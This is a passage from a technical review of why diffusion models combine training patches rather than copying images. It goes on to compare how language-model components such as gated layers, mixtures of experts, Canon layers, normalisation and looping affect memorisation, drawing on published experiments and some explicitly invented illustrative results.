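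They also prove that if generation converges, each pixel in the finished image has exactly the same value as the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches the patch around it. The image is then a mosaic of training patches that agree with their surroundings.

### A ring of six pixels

In a small example, the images are rings of six pixels, and each neighbourhood is a pixel and its two neighbours. The training set contains one all-black ring (every pixel −1) and one all-white ring (every pixel 1). Both local denoisers then have the same formula:

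D(y)(q) = tanh((y(q−1) + y(q) + y(q+1))/σ²)

The ideal denoiser has the same form but adds up all six pixels. Suppose that late in generation, at a low noise level, the ring is (0.9, 0.7, −0.2, −0.8, −0.6, 0.1). The six values sum to 0.1, so the ideal denoiser moves every pixel towards white. The sums over each pixel and its two neighbours are 1.7, 1.4, −0.3, −1.6, −1.3 and 0.4. The local denoisers therefore move the first, second and sixth pixels towards white and the other three towards black, which produces a pattern that is not in the training set.

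For these training images, the condition on finished images requires each pixel to have the majority colour of its neighbourhood, so at least one neighbour must share its colour. Of the 64 black-and-white patterns, 20 meet this condition. Two of them have a single colour. The other 18 have one black run and one white run, each at least two pixels long, because the black run can be 2, 3 or 4 pixels long and start at any of six positions. The local denoisers therefore have 20 possible outputs, compared with 2 for the ideal denoiser.

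There are 324 such patterns with 12 pixels and 103,684 with 24, but the ideal denoiser still has only two outputs. The condition does not specify how often each pattern appears.

Locality does not always prevent copying. With a single training image, the only patch available at each position comes from that image, so the local denoiser reproduces it exactly. Locality can produce new images only when there are several training images whose parts can fit together.

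### The match with trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formulas on two convolutional networks without attention. The first was a small ResNet with eight layers of 3×3 filters, giving it a receptive field of 17×17 pixels on 32×32 images. The second was a U-Net, which processes the image at progressively lower resolutions and then restores the full size. Its receptive field covers the whole image.

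They gave each trained network and each formula the same starting noise and compared the final images pixel by pixel, using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. These are the median values over 100 images, with 150 generation steps for the networks and 20 for the formulas:

| Network and data | Equivariant local | Local | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
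| ResNet, CelebA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| U-Net, MNIST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| U-Net, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| U-Net, CelebA | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The paper's main text gives 0.90 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the network run for 20 generation steps. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for why running the network for more steps improves its match with a 20-step formula.

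Predicting individual images is a much harder test than predicting an average property, such as how often a network copies. The formulas also reproduce specific mistakes. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the equivariant local denoiser produced similar errors from the same noise. In the last 30% of the generation process, the neighbourhoods were less than about five pixels wide, so nothing kept the number of legs consistent across the image.

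These comparisons show that the networks behave like local denoisers, but not that convolution is the reason. Kamb and Ganguli tested the role of architecture more directly by training a ResNet on MNIST with circular padding, which joins opposite edges of the image and so removes information about position. Both the network and the formula then produced images that looked more like textures and less like single digits. The equivariant local denoiser still matched the network fairly well (0.77), while the local denoiser, which uses each pixel's position, did not (0.36). Changing the padding while keeping the data the same changed the output as the theory predicted, which supports the role of equivariance and borders in the ResNet. The experiment did not vary locality.

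The CelebA results suggest that architecture and data interact. The portraits are aligned, so a pixel's position strongly indicates whether it belongs to an eye or a mouth. The U-Net can detect the border from anywhere in the image, and its outputs were better predicted by the formula that uses position. The equivariant formula was better for the ResNet, which can't detect the border from near the centre of the image. On the other data sets, the U-Net appeared to make little use of position away from the border, although it could have.

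### Adding attention

Self-attention can connect any two parts of an image in one layer, so it violates the locality assumption. Even so, the local formulas predicted the outputs of a publicly available U-Net with attention much better than the ideal denoiser did (0.77 against 0.48). Kamb and Ganguli used the same neighbourhood sizes they had measured on their ResNet.

In the largest group of images, the network with attention seemed to turn the patch mosaic into a coherent object, often by separating it from a smoother background. Other images matched the mosaic closely but showed nothing recognisable, or were coherent but looked little like the mosaic.

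The drop from 0.90 for the U-Net without attention to 0.77 for the network with attention doesn't measure the effect of attention, because another developer trained the second network, and its training recipe and other components may have differed too. Measuring the effect would require training the same U-Net with and without its attention layers, and fitting the neighbourhood sizes separately for each.

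### Measuring the neighbourhood

The theory does not predict the size of the neighbourhoods, so at each noise level Kamb and Ganguli tried a range of sizes and chose the one whose predictions best matched the trained network. The best size fell steadily during generation and ended at 3×3.

This fitting sets only one number per noise level, while each colour image contains 3,072 values, so it does not explain the high r² values. It does limit the causal claim, because the theory explains what a network with these neighbourhoods will generate but not why the network has them.

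The finite receptive field can explain part of the limit in the ResNet, whose neighbourhoods can't exceed 17×17, but not the limit in the U-Net, which has access to the whole image and still behaves locally. Kamb and Ganguli suspect that each network uses the largest neighbourhood it can model efficiently with its weights. Small patches are easier to model because they differ from one another in fewer ways. Equivariance makes whole images even harder to model, because a 32×32 image has 1,024 shifted versions.

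### Locality from correlations between pixels

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the neighbourhoods come from the training images. They start from the best linear denoiser, also called the Wiener filter. If the average training image is zero and the covariance matrix of the pixels has eigenvectors U and eigenvalues λₖ, the denoiser multiplies the noisy image by

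W = U diag(λₖ/(λₖ + σ²)) Uᵀ

The matrix W keeps the patterns that vary much more than the noise and suppresses the rest. Row q of W gives the weight of each input pixel in the prediction for pixel q.

Take two pixels that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum and difference are the two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. The formula gives these weights for the prediction of the first pixel:

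| Noise variance σ² | Weight on the first pixel | Weight on the second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The second pixel is useful when there is a lot of noise, because it carries nearly the same information as the first. It adds little when the noise is low, because the first pixel is already accurate by itself. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the second pixel's weight would be zero at any noise level.

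In natural photographs, nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, so the linear denoiser uses a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli measured the same pattern in their networks but could not derive it. The linear denoiser produces it from the data's covariance alone, without convolution.

Other work finds a large linear part in trained diffusion models. Wang and Vastola (2025), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, report that replacing the first 20–30% of the generation steps with a formula based on this linear part does not reduce quality. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) likewise looks for the origin of local denoising in the structure of the data.

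### Changing the architecture and changing the data

Lukoianov and colleagues compared the sensitivity fields of a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on CIFAR-10. A sensitivity field shows how strongly one output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. Both networks' fields were local, shrank as the noise fell, and resembled those of the linear denoiser. Local behaviour therefore does not require a convolutional architecture.

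On CelebA-HQ, a set of aligned portraits, the U-Net's fields were not always local. An output pixel near one eye also responded to the area around the other eye, as expected if the fields followed correlations in the data. The field's shape also depended on the output pixel's position, even though the network shared its weights across positions.

Their strongest evidence comes from altering the training data. They added a faint W to every CIFAR-10 image, with a new random colour each time. This left the average image unchanged but made all the pixels in the W vary together. They then trained a U-Net from scratch on the altered images.

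The trained network's sensitivity field included the W at noise levels well below the strength of the added signal, where the field of a U-Net trained on ordinary images had shrunk to a small spot. A repeat of the experiment with a pattern five times as strong also produced the W. Since only the data changed, these results are good causal evidence that correlations in the training images shape a U-Net's sensitivity fields.

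### Comparing the formulas

Lukoianov and colleagues also used the linear denoiser to build a new formula for predicting a network's output. For each pixel, they used the input pixels with a large enough weight in W as the neighbourhood in the local denoiser, so they did not need to measure neighbourhoods in a trained network.

They compared it with the formula from Kamb and Ganguli and with a related one from Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, which measures neighbourhoods of any shape in a trained U-Net. The average r² over 128 generated images was:

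| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same U-Net trained with another seed | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The new formula had the highest r² of the five on all three data sets. Lukoianov and colleagues also say that the linear denoiser beats all the earlier formulas, but that depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, the formula from Niedoba and colleagues had a higher r² than the linear denoiser but also a higher mean squared error.

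Kamb and Ganguli reported much higher values, but these results don't refute theirs because the two studies used different U-Nets and test procedures. The studies may also have used different versions of r², since Kamb and Ganguli label their values as correlations, whereas the values here can be negative.

The last row of the table shows how much of the output is reproducible. On MNIST, a second U-Net with the same architecture and data predicted the first one's output almost perfectly, while the best formula reached only 0.49. Much of what these U-Nets reliably learn is therefore missing from a formula whose neighbourhoods depend only on the covariance of the pixels. The missing part could come from the architecture, the training recipe or more complex statistics of the data. Comparing the two U-Nets can't show which, because they share all of these.

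### What the data cannot explain alone

Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that locality comes from the data and not from the architecture of convolutional networks. Their experiments support the claim about the data better than the claim about the architecture.

The linear denoiser is the best solution only among linear functions, so it depends on that restriction as well as on the data. In the example with training values of −1 and 1, the best linear prediction for y = 0.2 at σ = 0.2 is 0.19, which keeps nearly all of the input. The ideal denoiser predicts 0.9999 from the same data. Something besides the data must therefore lead a trained network towards the linear kind of solution. Correlations between pixels can explain the shape of the neighbourhood once the network has this bias, but they don't explain why it has the bias.

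The claim also can't hold for every architecture. Each output pixel of the small ResNet can depend on at most 289 of the image's 1,024 positions, whatever the training data. If Lukoianov and colleagues had trained this ResNet on the images with the W, its sensitivity field could have included only the parts of the W within eight pixels of the output pixel.

The studies also got different results for equivariance. Lukoianov and colleagues found that adding it to their formula did not improve the predictions, whereas it clearly helped Kamb and Ganguli predict the outputs of their ResNets. These results are compatible if a U-Net learns to use position when position is informative in the data, while a small ResNet can't use position away from the image border.

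Niedoba and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the preference. They found a similar bias towards local denoising in several architectures, and suggest that local operations approximate the training objective well over much of the training distribution. If so, a network gains little from using distant pixels, whatever its architecture. But the ideal denoiser still has a lower training loss, so this explanation does not show why training fails to reach it.

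Lukoianov and colleagues summarise earlier work by Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2023) that gives the network a larger role. That work found that networks in effect project images onto a small set of patterns adapted to the image's structure, and that this bias suits photographs well. This bias could act together with the correlations in the data.

### Stopping before memorisation

Training may also end before the network reaches the ideal denoiser. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025) distinguishes the time when a model begins to generate good images from the later time when it begins to reproduce training images. Stopping training between these times gives a model that generates new images even though it has enough capacity to memorise.

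They describe three regimes that depend on the number of training images n and the number of weights p. If n is very small for the given p, the model memorises. If n exceeds a threshold that depends on p, the architecture and the data, the model can't represent the memorising solution, and they call this architectural regularisation. In the large regime between these two, the model could memorise but generalises if training stops early enough. More data makes early stopping easier because copying starts later, as *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* found.

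This account could explain the behaviour of the U-Net that Kamb and Ganguli trained. They trained every network for 300 epochs with a learning rate that halved about every 50 epochs. The step sizes add up to about the same total as 71 epochs at the initial rate, so training had slowed long before it ended. They did not report whether the U-Net would have copied images after longer training at a higher rate.

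Longer training can't remove the ResNet's limited receptive field, so the two explanations lead to different predictions for the two networks. Suppose a researcher trained both on the same 1,000 varied photographs for many times longer than usual. If limited training time keeps the U-Net from memorising, it should eventually copy whole photographs, while the ResNet should keep combining patches. If neither network copied, something else, such as too few weights, would have to explain why the U-Net doesn't memorise. If both copied, the patches in such a small training set might fit together only as whole photographs, and the researcher should repeat the test with more images.

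The U-Net and the diffusion transformer had similar sensitivity fields at the end of training, but one might start to memorise much sooner than the other if training continued. Measuring both the fields and the copying throughout training would show whether this happens.

### Varying the data and the architecture together

To separate the effects of data and architecture, a researcher has to vary both in the same experiment. One useful change to the data is to scramble the pixels of every training image in the same random order, so that pixels that vary together are usually far apart. The distances between whole images stay the same, so the ideal denoiser and the linear denoiser both make the same predictions as before, with the pixels in the new order. If scrambling changes how much a network copies its training images, the cause must be the way its architecture or training treats neighbouring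 pixels.

The networks should include the small ResNet, a U-Net and a transformer. The transformer should treat each pixel as a separate position with its own learned position embedding, because grouping pixels into square patches would build in a preference for neighbouring pixels. Each combination needs several random seeds and the same range of training recipes.

Suppose the researcher measures how much of a central pixel's total sensitivity lies within a 17×17 window around it. A field spread evenly over the image would score 0.28. These results are invented:

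| Network | Ordinary photographs | Scrambled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| U-Net | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Transformer | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The networks differ by at most 0.10 on ordinary photographs, but by up to 0.70 on scrambled ones. The effect of the data also varies by network, from zero for the ResNet to 0.60 for the transformer. Because architecture and data interact this strongly, no single percentage could describe the architecture's contribution.

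The invented results show why the similar fields on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence against an effect of architecture. Natural photographs and convolution both lead a model to rely on nearby pixels, so a comparison on such photographs can't show what happens when the data and the architecture conflict. The experiment with the W creates a conflict, but only for the U-Net.

The researcher would also need to measure copying, because a local sensitivity field is only the proposed link between architecture and memorisation. Which images a model copies depends on the data set and on how copies are counted, so the comparison should use the same measure for every network and include models retrained without some of the images. If scrambling made the U-Net's sensitivity field less local but did not change how much the network copied, locality would probably not be what keeps it from memorising.

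A more direct test would change locality within one architecture. In a transformer, a mask can block attention beyond a chosen distance. If the mask limits the whole network's receptive field, the researcher can vary that limit while keeping the number of weights, the data and the training recipe the same. If locality prevents copying, networks with smaller receptive fields should copy less, even after long training. The researcher should also record the training loss, because a strict limit could reduce copying by making the model worse at denoising in general.

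Changing the width of a U-Net would test the two explanations of neighbourhood size. If the number of weights limits the neighbourhood, as Kamb and Ganguli suspect, a wider network should use larger neighbourhoods at the same noise level. If the neighbourhood instead follows the linear denoiser, which depends only on the covariance of the data, width should make no difference. Changing the size of the training set would be a similar test, because a larger random sample has nearly the same covariance but gives the network many more patches to model.

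## Comparing components of language models

In image models, correlations between pixels make it hard to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. With language models, researchers can avoid part of this problem by training on random invented facts, which a model can reliably get right only by storing them.

### Stored facts in bits per weight

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained transformers on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. These attributes amount to 47.6 bits per person. With a million people, each name adds 7.3 bits, because the names come from 160 million possibilities. A million biographies therefore contain about 55 million bits.

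The number of bits that a model has stored per weight is estimated as

R = [N log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀/e^p₂)] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's average losses on names and attributes are p₁ and p₂, and P is its number of weights. A model that can only guess the attributes scores no bits for them. If it narrows each birth city from 200 equally likely options to two, it scores all but one of the bits for each city. The measure is close to a counterfactual memorisation score, because a model that never trained on a person could only guess.

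Allen-Zhu and Li measured stored facts rather than copied text. They worded each biography in many different ways, so a model had to connect the facts to the person rather than to one fixed passage. When they used a single wording for each person, models stored slightly less. Their earlier work found that models trained on single-wording biographies could reproduce the text but almost never answer questions about it. A component could therefore increase factual knowledge without increasing word-for-word copying, or the reverse.

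A model with 100 million weights can't score above 0.55 on a million biographies, because the biographies contain nothing more to store. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore varied the number of people and the size of the model (from 1 million to 500 million weights) and looked for the highest value of R. They also varied the number of exposures, meaning how many times each fact appears in training, in any wording.

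| Network | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | About 2 bits per weight | About 1 bit per weight |
| LLaMA and Mistral designs, with gated layers | About the same as GPT-2 | Up to 1.3 times lower |
| GPT-2 without feed-forward layers | About the same as GPT-2 | More than 1.5 times lower |
| GPT-2 with 32 experts per layer | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

The feed-forward layers are the small fully connected networks that follow self-attention. Models without them still stored about 2 bits per weight, so attention layers can store facts too. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) calls Morris and colleagues' measurement of 3.6 bits per weight a refinement of this figure, but the two figures measure different things. The 3.6 bits come from random sequences, which a model has to store token by token, while the 2 bits count only the facts in the biographies.

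### Gated layers

An ordinary feed-forward layer computes Vσ(Wx), where σ is the activation function and V and W are matrices of weights. A gated layer computes V(σ(W₁x) · (W₂x)), so it multiplies two sets of responses before applying V. Many recent language models use gated layers.

The LLaMA design differs from GPT-2 in several other ways, including its activation function and tokeniser. To find out which difference mattered at 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li changed LLaMA step by step towards GPT-2. Replacing the gated layers with ordinary ones noticeably improved storage in the larger models. Changing the activation function or adding constants to the normalisation layers made no noticeable difference. The smallest models also needed GPT-2's tokeniser.

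This comparison is a good example of isolating a component, but it favoured the gated networks. The researchers reported the best result from three learning rates for those networks and used only one learning rate for the ordinary networks.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the loss to slower and less stable training. The results at 1,000 exposures support this, because a network with less capacity would still be behind after longer training. The gap therefore matters mainly for facts that appear rarely in the training text.

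The size of the gap may differ on real text. When seven eighths of the training text was biographies of other people who rarely appeared twice, a model stored 20 times less about the people of interest after 100 exposures. Putting a special token in front of the useful biographies reduced this to a factor of two. These effects of the data are much larger than the effect of gated layers, and could interact with it.

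### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights, called its active weights, for each token. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri et al., 2024) argues that adding experts improves a model's memorisation much more than its reasoning.

The memorisation task uses n random sequences, each with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1, so there are 2ⁿ ways to label them. A network with W weights of c bits each can compute at most 2^(cW) functions, so it needs at least n/c weights to be able to memorise every possible labelling. This limit applies to every architecture, but in a mixture of experts the router can send about n/K sequences to each of K experts, so that each expert has to memorise only the sequences it receives.

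Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a dense network (one without experts) of width 100 needs about a million weights to memorise a million sequences, and it uses all of those weights on every input. In a network of the same width with 100 experts, each expert needs about 10,000 weights to memorise about 10,000 sequences, and the router needs another 10,000. The total is still about a million, but only 20,000 weights are active at a time.

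The argument about reasoning uses a graph, a set of points with connections between some of them. The task is to decide whether a two-step path connects two given points, which means checking whether they share a neighbour. In a one-layer transformer, attention has to compress the list of connections into a summary before the experts receive it. The summary has to be nearly as wide as the number of points in the graph to describe both sets of neighbours. If it is too narrow, the experts cannot recover the missing information, however many there are. Given the same total number of weights, a network with 64 experts is about eight times narrower than a dense one, so it can fail where the dense network succeeds.

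The proof covers only one layer, so Jelassi and colleagues also trained 12-layer models, which in the memorisation task learned phone books that matched random five-letter names with random eight-digit numbers. The score was the largest phone book a model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. The score depended on the total number of weights and hardly at all on the number of active ones. One model with 42 million active weights stored more than a dense model with ten times as many.

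In the reasoning task, the models trained on a million graphs and had to find shortest paths in new graphs with 50 points. Accuracy rose with the number of active weights, and extra experts gave little consistent benefit. However, the researchers always used two experts per token and 12 layers, so models with more active weights were also wider. Changing the number of active experts while keeping the width fixed would show whether reasoning depends on width, as in the proof, or on the amount of computation.

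Jelassi and colleagues found a similar division in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. At the same total size, models with experts roughly matched dense ones on factual questions and did worse on common sense and mathematics. At the same perplexity on held-out text, the models with experts did better on factual questions and about equally well on reasoning, so experts shifted the balance towards factual recall.

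They also compared the models' accuracy on mathematics problems from the training data with their accuracy on standard test problems. Above 159 million weights, this gap was larger for models with experts than for dense models of the same total size. That may reflect more memorisation, but the training problems were only similar to the test problems. The gap could also be larger because narrower models are worse at solving new problems. Retraining the models without some of the training problems would give a proper counterfactual score.

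Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixture-of-experts models stored 1.3 times less per weight than dense ones after 1,000 exposures, while the phone-book experiment found no difference. The phone-book measure may be too coarse to detect this gap. Its larger phone books differed in size by half a million entries, so models with true capacities of 1.5 million and 1.95 million entries would get the same score. Still, in both experiments, the mixture-of-experts models used nearly all their weights for storage, even though few were active at a time (8.8% in the model with 32 experts).

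It is less clear how quickly mixture-of-experts models memorise. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that a 32-expert model may store ten times less than a dense one after 100 exposures, whereas the earlier figure for this condition was 1.5 times less. If the tenfold loss were typical, the model would store about 0.1 bits per weight after 100 exposures. The result for 1,000 exposures implies 1.5 bits per weight, which is 15 times as much storage from ten times as many exposures, so memorisation would have to speed up during training. The tenfold figure may describe particular model sizes, while the factor of 1.5 compares the highest capacities.

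### Canon layers

The 2025 study by Allen-Zhu introduces a small component called the Canon layer, which mixes information between neighbouring tokens. If hₜ is the list of numbers that represents the token at position t, the layer outputs

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Each w is a list of trainable weights that multiply the representation element by element. The layer is therefore a short convolution over the text, with weights shared across positions. Designers can insert it before or inside the attention and feed-forward layers.

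This could help when a text contains "A B" and later "A", and the model has to predict B. Attention normally needs two layers for this. The first copies information about A into the position of B, and the second searches for that information when A appears again. A Canon layer can do the first step with less computation. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128, but a width of 16 was enough with Canon layers or a second attention layer.

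Allen-Zhu compared architectures on five artificial tasks, because results from ordinary training at a scale universities can afford were too noisy. In models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, changing only the random seed shifted scores by up to 4 percentage points on one language test and 9 on a test of retrieving information from documents. These models also did no better than guessing on simple questions that required combining two facts.

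In the artificial tasks, the compared models had similar sizes and trained for the same number of steps on the same data in the same order. Allen-Zhu tried several learning rates for each and reported the best result. Adding Canon layers to a standard transformer increased its number of weights by at most 0.5%, with the following effects:

- The number of steps that the model could follow in a chain of connections increased by two to four times.
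- The amount of factual knowledge stored after 100 exposures increased by 10–15% in models with gated layers.
- In models with 32 experts, at least half the storage lost by adding experts came back.

The effect of Canon layers on storage depends on the model's other components. Canon layers recovered about half the storage loss caused by gated layers, while GPT-2 models with ordinary feed-forward layers had no such loss to recover. This supports the idea that gated layers store less because they train slowly, since adding Canon layers, which speed up training, reduces the gap.

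The large improvement in following chains of connections needs an explanation other than saving one attention layer, which should mainly help with the first step of the chain. The learning curves for one-step questions were almost identical with and without Canon layers in some cases, but the curves for longer chains differed greatly. Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the benefit.

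Allen-Zhu proposes that Canon layers help a network to learn in stages. To learn to answer a three-step question, the network has to adjust the features it uses for two steps, in lower layers and at earlier positions in the text. Canon layers give the gradient a direct route back to those positions. The experiment with the first block rules out the simplest alternative, but it doesn't test this route directly. A direct test would block the gradient that Canon layers carry to earlier tokens while leaving the forward calculation unchanged.

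Allen-Zhu says that Canon layers help a transformer learn faster, and that a transformer without them might reach similar accuracy with unlimited data and training steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series, tests the layers in models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, where they increase the number of weights by only 0.15% to 0.07%.

Convolutions similar to Canon layers can also confound comparisons between families of language models. Mamba-2, a relative of recurrent networks, already contains one. When Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba-2 performed no better than gated linear attention, a simpler design that summarises earlier text in a matrix of fixed size. With Canon layers added, gated linear attention matched or outperformed Mamba-2. Researchers who compare the ordinary versions of the two could therefore wrongly attribute Mamba-2's advantage to how it updates its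 state, when the advantage comes mainly from the convolution.

### Memory for the prompt and memory in the weights

Mamba and linear attention compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, as recurrent networks do, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the text. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of model on copying a random string.

A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values. Everything that the model writes after reading the string depends on this state, so the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different answers. If there are D possible tokens and the string has length L, there are Dᴸ equally likely strings, and the error rate is at least

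1 − 2ᵇ/Dᴸ

For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 values, but there are 4,096 strings of 12 zeros and ones. At least 3,072 of these strings must lead to a wrong answer, so the error rate is at least 75%.

A two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings by searching the original for the last few tokens it wrote and then writing the token that follows them. This works as long as no sequence of that length appears twice in the original. The transformer's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

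Jelassi and colleagues compared how well transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights copy strings. Transformers needed about 100 times fewer training examples than Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, transformers also copied longer strings much better than Mamba and an LSTM, whose accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. The LSTM's results are less comparable because it had only about 40 million weights, as larger LSTMs were hard to train.

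Limited state size can't explain these results. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit in 45 32-bit numbers. Allen-Zhu found the same when testing how well models follow chains of connections. The text in one test contained less than 1,700 bits of relevant information, but a Mamba-2 model had a state of about 1.2 million numbers. Transformers could still follow chains two to four times as long when every architecture had Canon layers.

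Allen-Zhu attributes this to errors in storing and retrieving information, which add up over several steps. If the errors are independent, an eight-step chain succeeds 66% of the time when each step is 95% accurate, and 92% of the time when each step is 99% accurate. Models with a fixed-size state had trouble reaching 99% accuracy even on one or two steps, which is consistent with this explanation. These models fail well before they reach the limit established by the counting argument.

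Copying from the prompt is different from memorising training data. When a model copies, the string is in its state or in earlier tokens that it can still read, whereas memorised training data is in its weights. A model that can copy any string has learned a rule, like a network that learns the identity function, and its counterfactual memorisation score is zero. *Repeat After Me* makes this distinction explicitly and tests only copying from the prompt.

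In Allen-Zhu's comparison, models with a fixed-size state stored about 1.4 times as much factual knowledge per weight as transformers, but were worse at retrieving information from the prompt. Ranking these architectures by how well they copy from the prompt would therefore put them in the wrong order for memorisation.

The result may show that fixed-size-state models memorise faster, not that they have a higher capacity. Allen-Zhu measured storage after only 100 exposures, and in the earlier experiments, a gap at that point could disappear after 1,000. Repeating the test with 1,000 exposures would settle whether their capacity is higher.

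### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the average from the list of numbers that represents a token and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies each number by a trainable gain and adds a trainable bias. In the original transformer, normalisation comes after the layer's output has been added to its input (post-normalisation). Most recent language models normalise the input to each attention or feed-forward layer instead (pre-normalisation):

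- Post-normalisation: x′ = LN(x + Attention(x))
- Pre-normalisation: x′ = x + Attention(LN(x))

In *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, Singhal and Kim (2025) studied seven models with pre-normalisation and six with post-normalisation. They gave random wrong labels to 1% of the training examples in classification tasks. They trained each model with and without layer norm's gains and biases, using three random seeds. They recorded how many wrong labels each model reproduced and how often it gave the true label instead.

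In the post-normalised models, removing the gains and biases reduced memorisation of the wrong labels. The models often gave the true labels for these examples, and their test accuracy stayed about the same. In the pre-normalised models, the same change lowered test accuracy, and the models still memorised many wrong labels or gave random answers. Removing these parameters from the early layers had the largest effect in both groups.

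Singhal and Kim conclude that layer normalisation is important for memorisation in one group and for learning in the other. Their results are evidence about the gains and biases, because the researchers removed these and left the normalisation itself in place.

The evidence about the position of normalisation is weaker, because the researchers did not move the normalisation within a model. All the post-normalised models were language models such as BERT, while the pre-normalised group included image models and text generators. The most closely matched pair is RoBERTa and a version of it with pre-normalisation. Training several such pairs from random weights, with and without the gains and biases, would show whether position causes the difference.

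The two positions also differ mathematically. With pre-normalisation, the gain and bias act just before a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If that layer can also add a constant, it could produce the same effect by changing its own weights and constant. The network can then represent the same functions without the gain and bias, although removing them can change the path of training. With post-normalisation, the normalisation's output also passes unchanged to the next addition, so later layers can't fully replace the gain and bias.

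A change in training is therefore the most likely explanation for the pre-normalised models. Singhal and Kim propose an explanation based on gradients. They measured how sensitive the loss is to the input of each normalisation layer, separately for wrongly labelled training examples and for test examples, and argue that the balance between these two sensitivities explains why the two groups behave differently. For a model that starts from pretrained weights, another possible explanation is that deleting its learned gains immediately changes its output, which could lower its accuracy by itself.

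Earlier studies disagree about whether normalisation encourages memorisation, partly because they tested different changes. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) removed only the gain and bias, which reduced overfitting and improved results on four data sets. *When Attention Meets Fast Recurrence* (2021) compared models with and without layer normalisation. Normalisation lowered the training loss of a language model with 108 million weights but raised its loss on held-out text. It slightly improved the held-out result of a smaller model with 41 million weights, so its effect may depend on model size.

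Tests with false labels are also inconsistent:

- *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports that four kinds of normalisation, including layer normalisation, all increased memorisation of false labels in convolutional networks.
- *To grok or not to grok* (2023) reports that batch normalisation helped networks trained on partly corrupted arithmetic to give the true answers, because its gains weakened the units that memorised. The same explanation did not hold for layer normalisation.

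The task in the second result has an exact rule, whereas no simple rule gives the label of every photograph. A component could make arbitrary labels easier to fit and also help a network find a rule when there is one.

### Repeated layers

A looped transformer passes its representations through the same block of layers several times. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes this as separating the depth of the computation from the number of weights. For example, a block of six layers used four times performs 24 layers of computation with the weights of six.

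Looping a model's layers can't raise the theoretical limit on memorisation, because W weights of c bits each allow at most 2^(cW) different networks, however often the layers repeat. But trained models store only about 2 bits in each 16-bit weight, so looping could still affect how much they store in practice.

Looping could plausibly help a model use what it has stored by running the same layers more than once. Suppose a question requires a person's employer and then the city where that employer is based. If the model stores both facts in the same layer, a single pass may use only one of them, because the second lookup depends on the result of the first. A second pass can use the other. An ordinary transformer would need to store the second fact in a later layer.

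*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) connects looping to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps. Each pass through the block can act as one of these steps without producing text, and in theory a looped model can simulate a chain of thought. This shows that the architecture can represent such reasoning, but not that training will produce it.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) presents Ouro, a family of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes through their layers, they matched other models with up to 12 billion weights on many benchmarks. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of looping, because the other models had different training data and recipes. Based on controlled experiments, the paper attributes the advantage to manipulating stored knowledge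 better, not to having more capacity to store it.

One would expect this result if capacity depends on the number of weights and reasoning depends on the number of layers a token passes through. A direct test would compare three models trained on the same invented biographies:

| Model | Weights in layers | Layers of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, used once | 1 unit | 6 |
| 6 layers, used four times | 1 unit | 24 |
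| 24 separate layers | 4 units | 24 |

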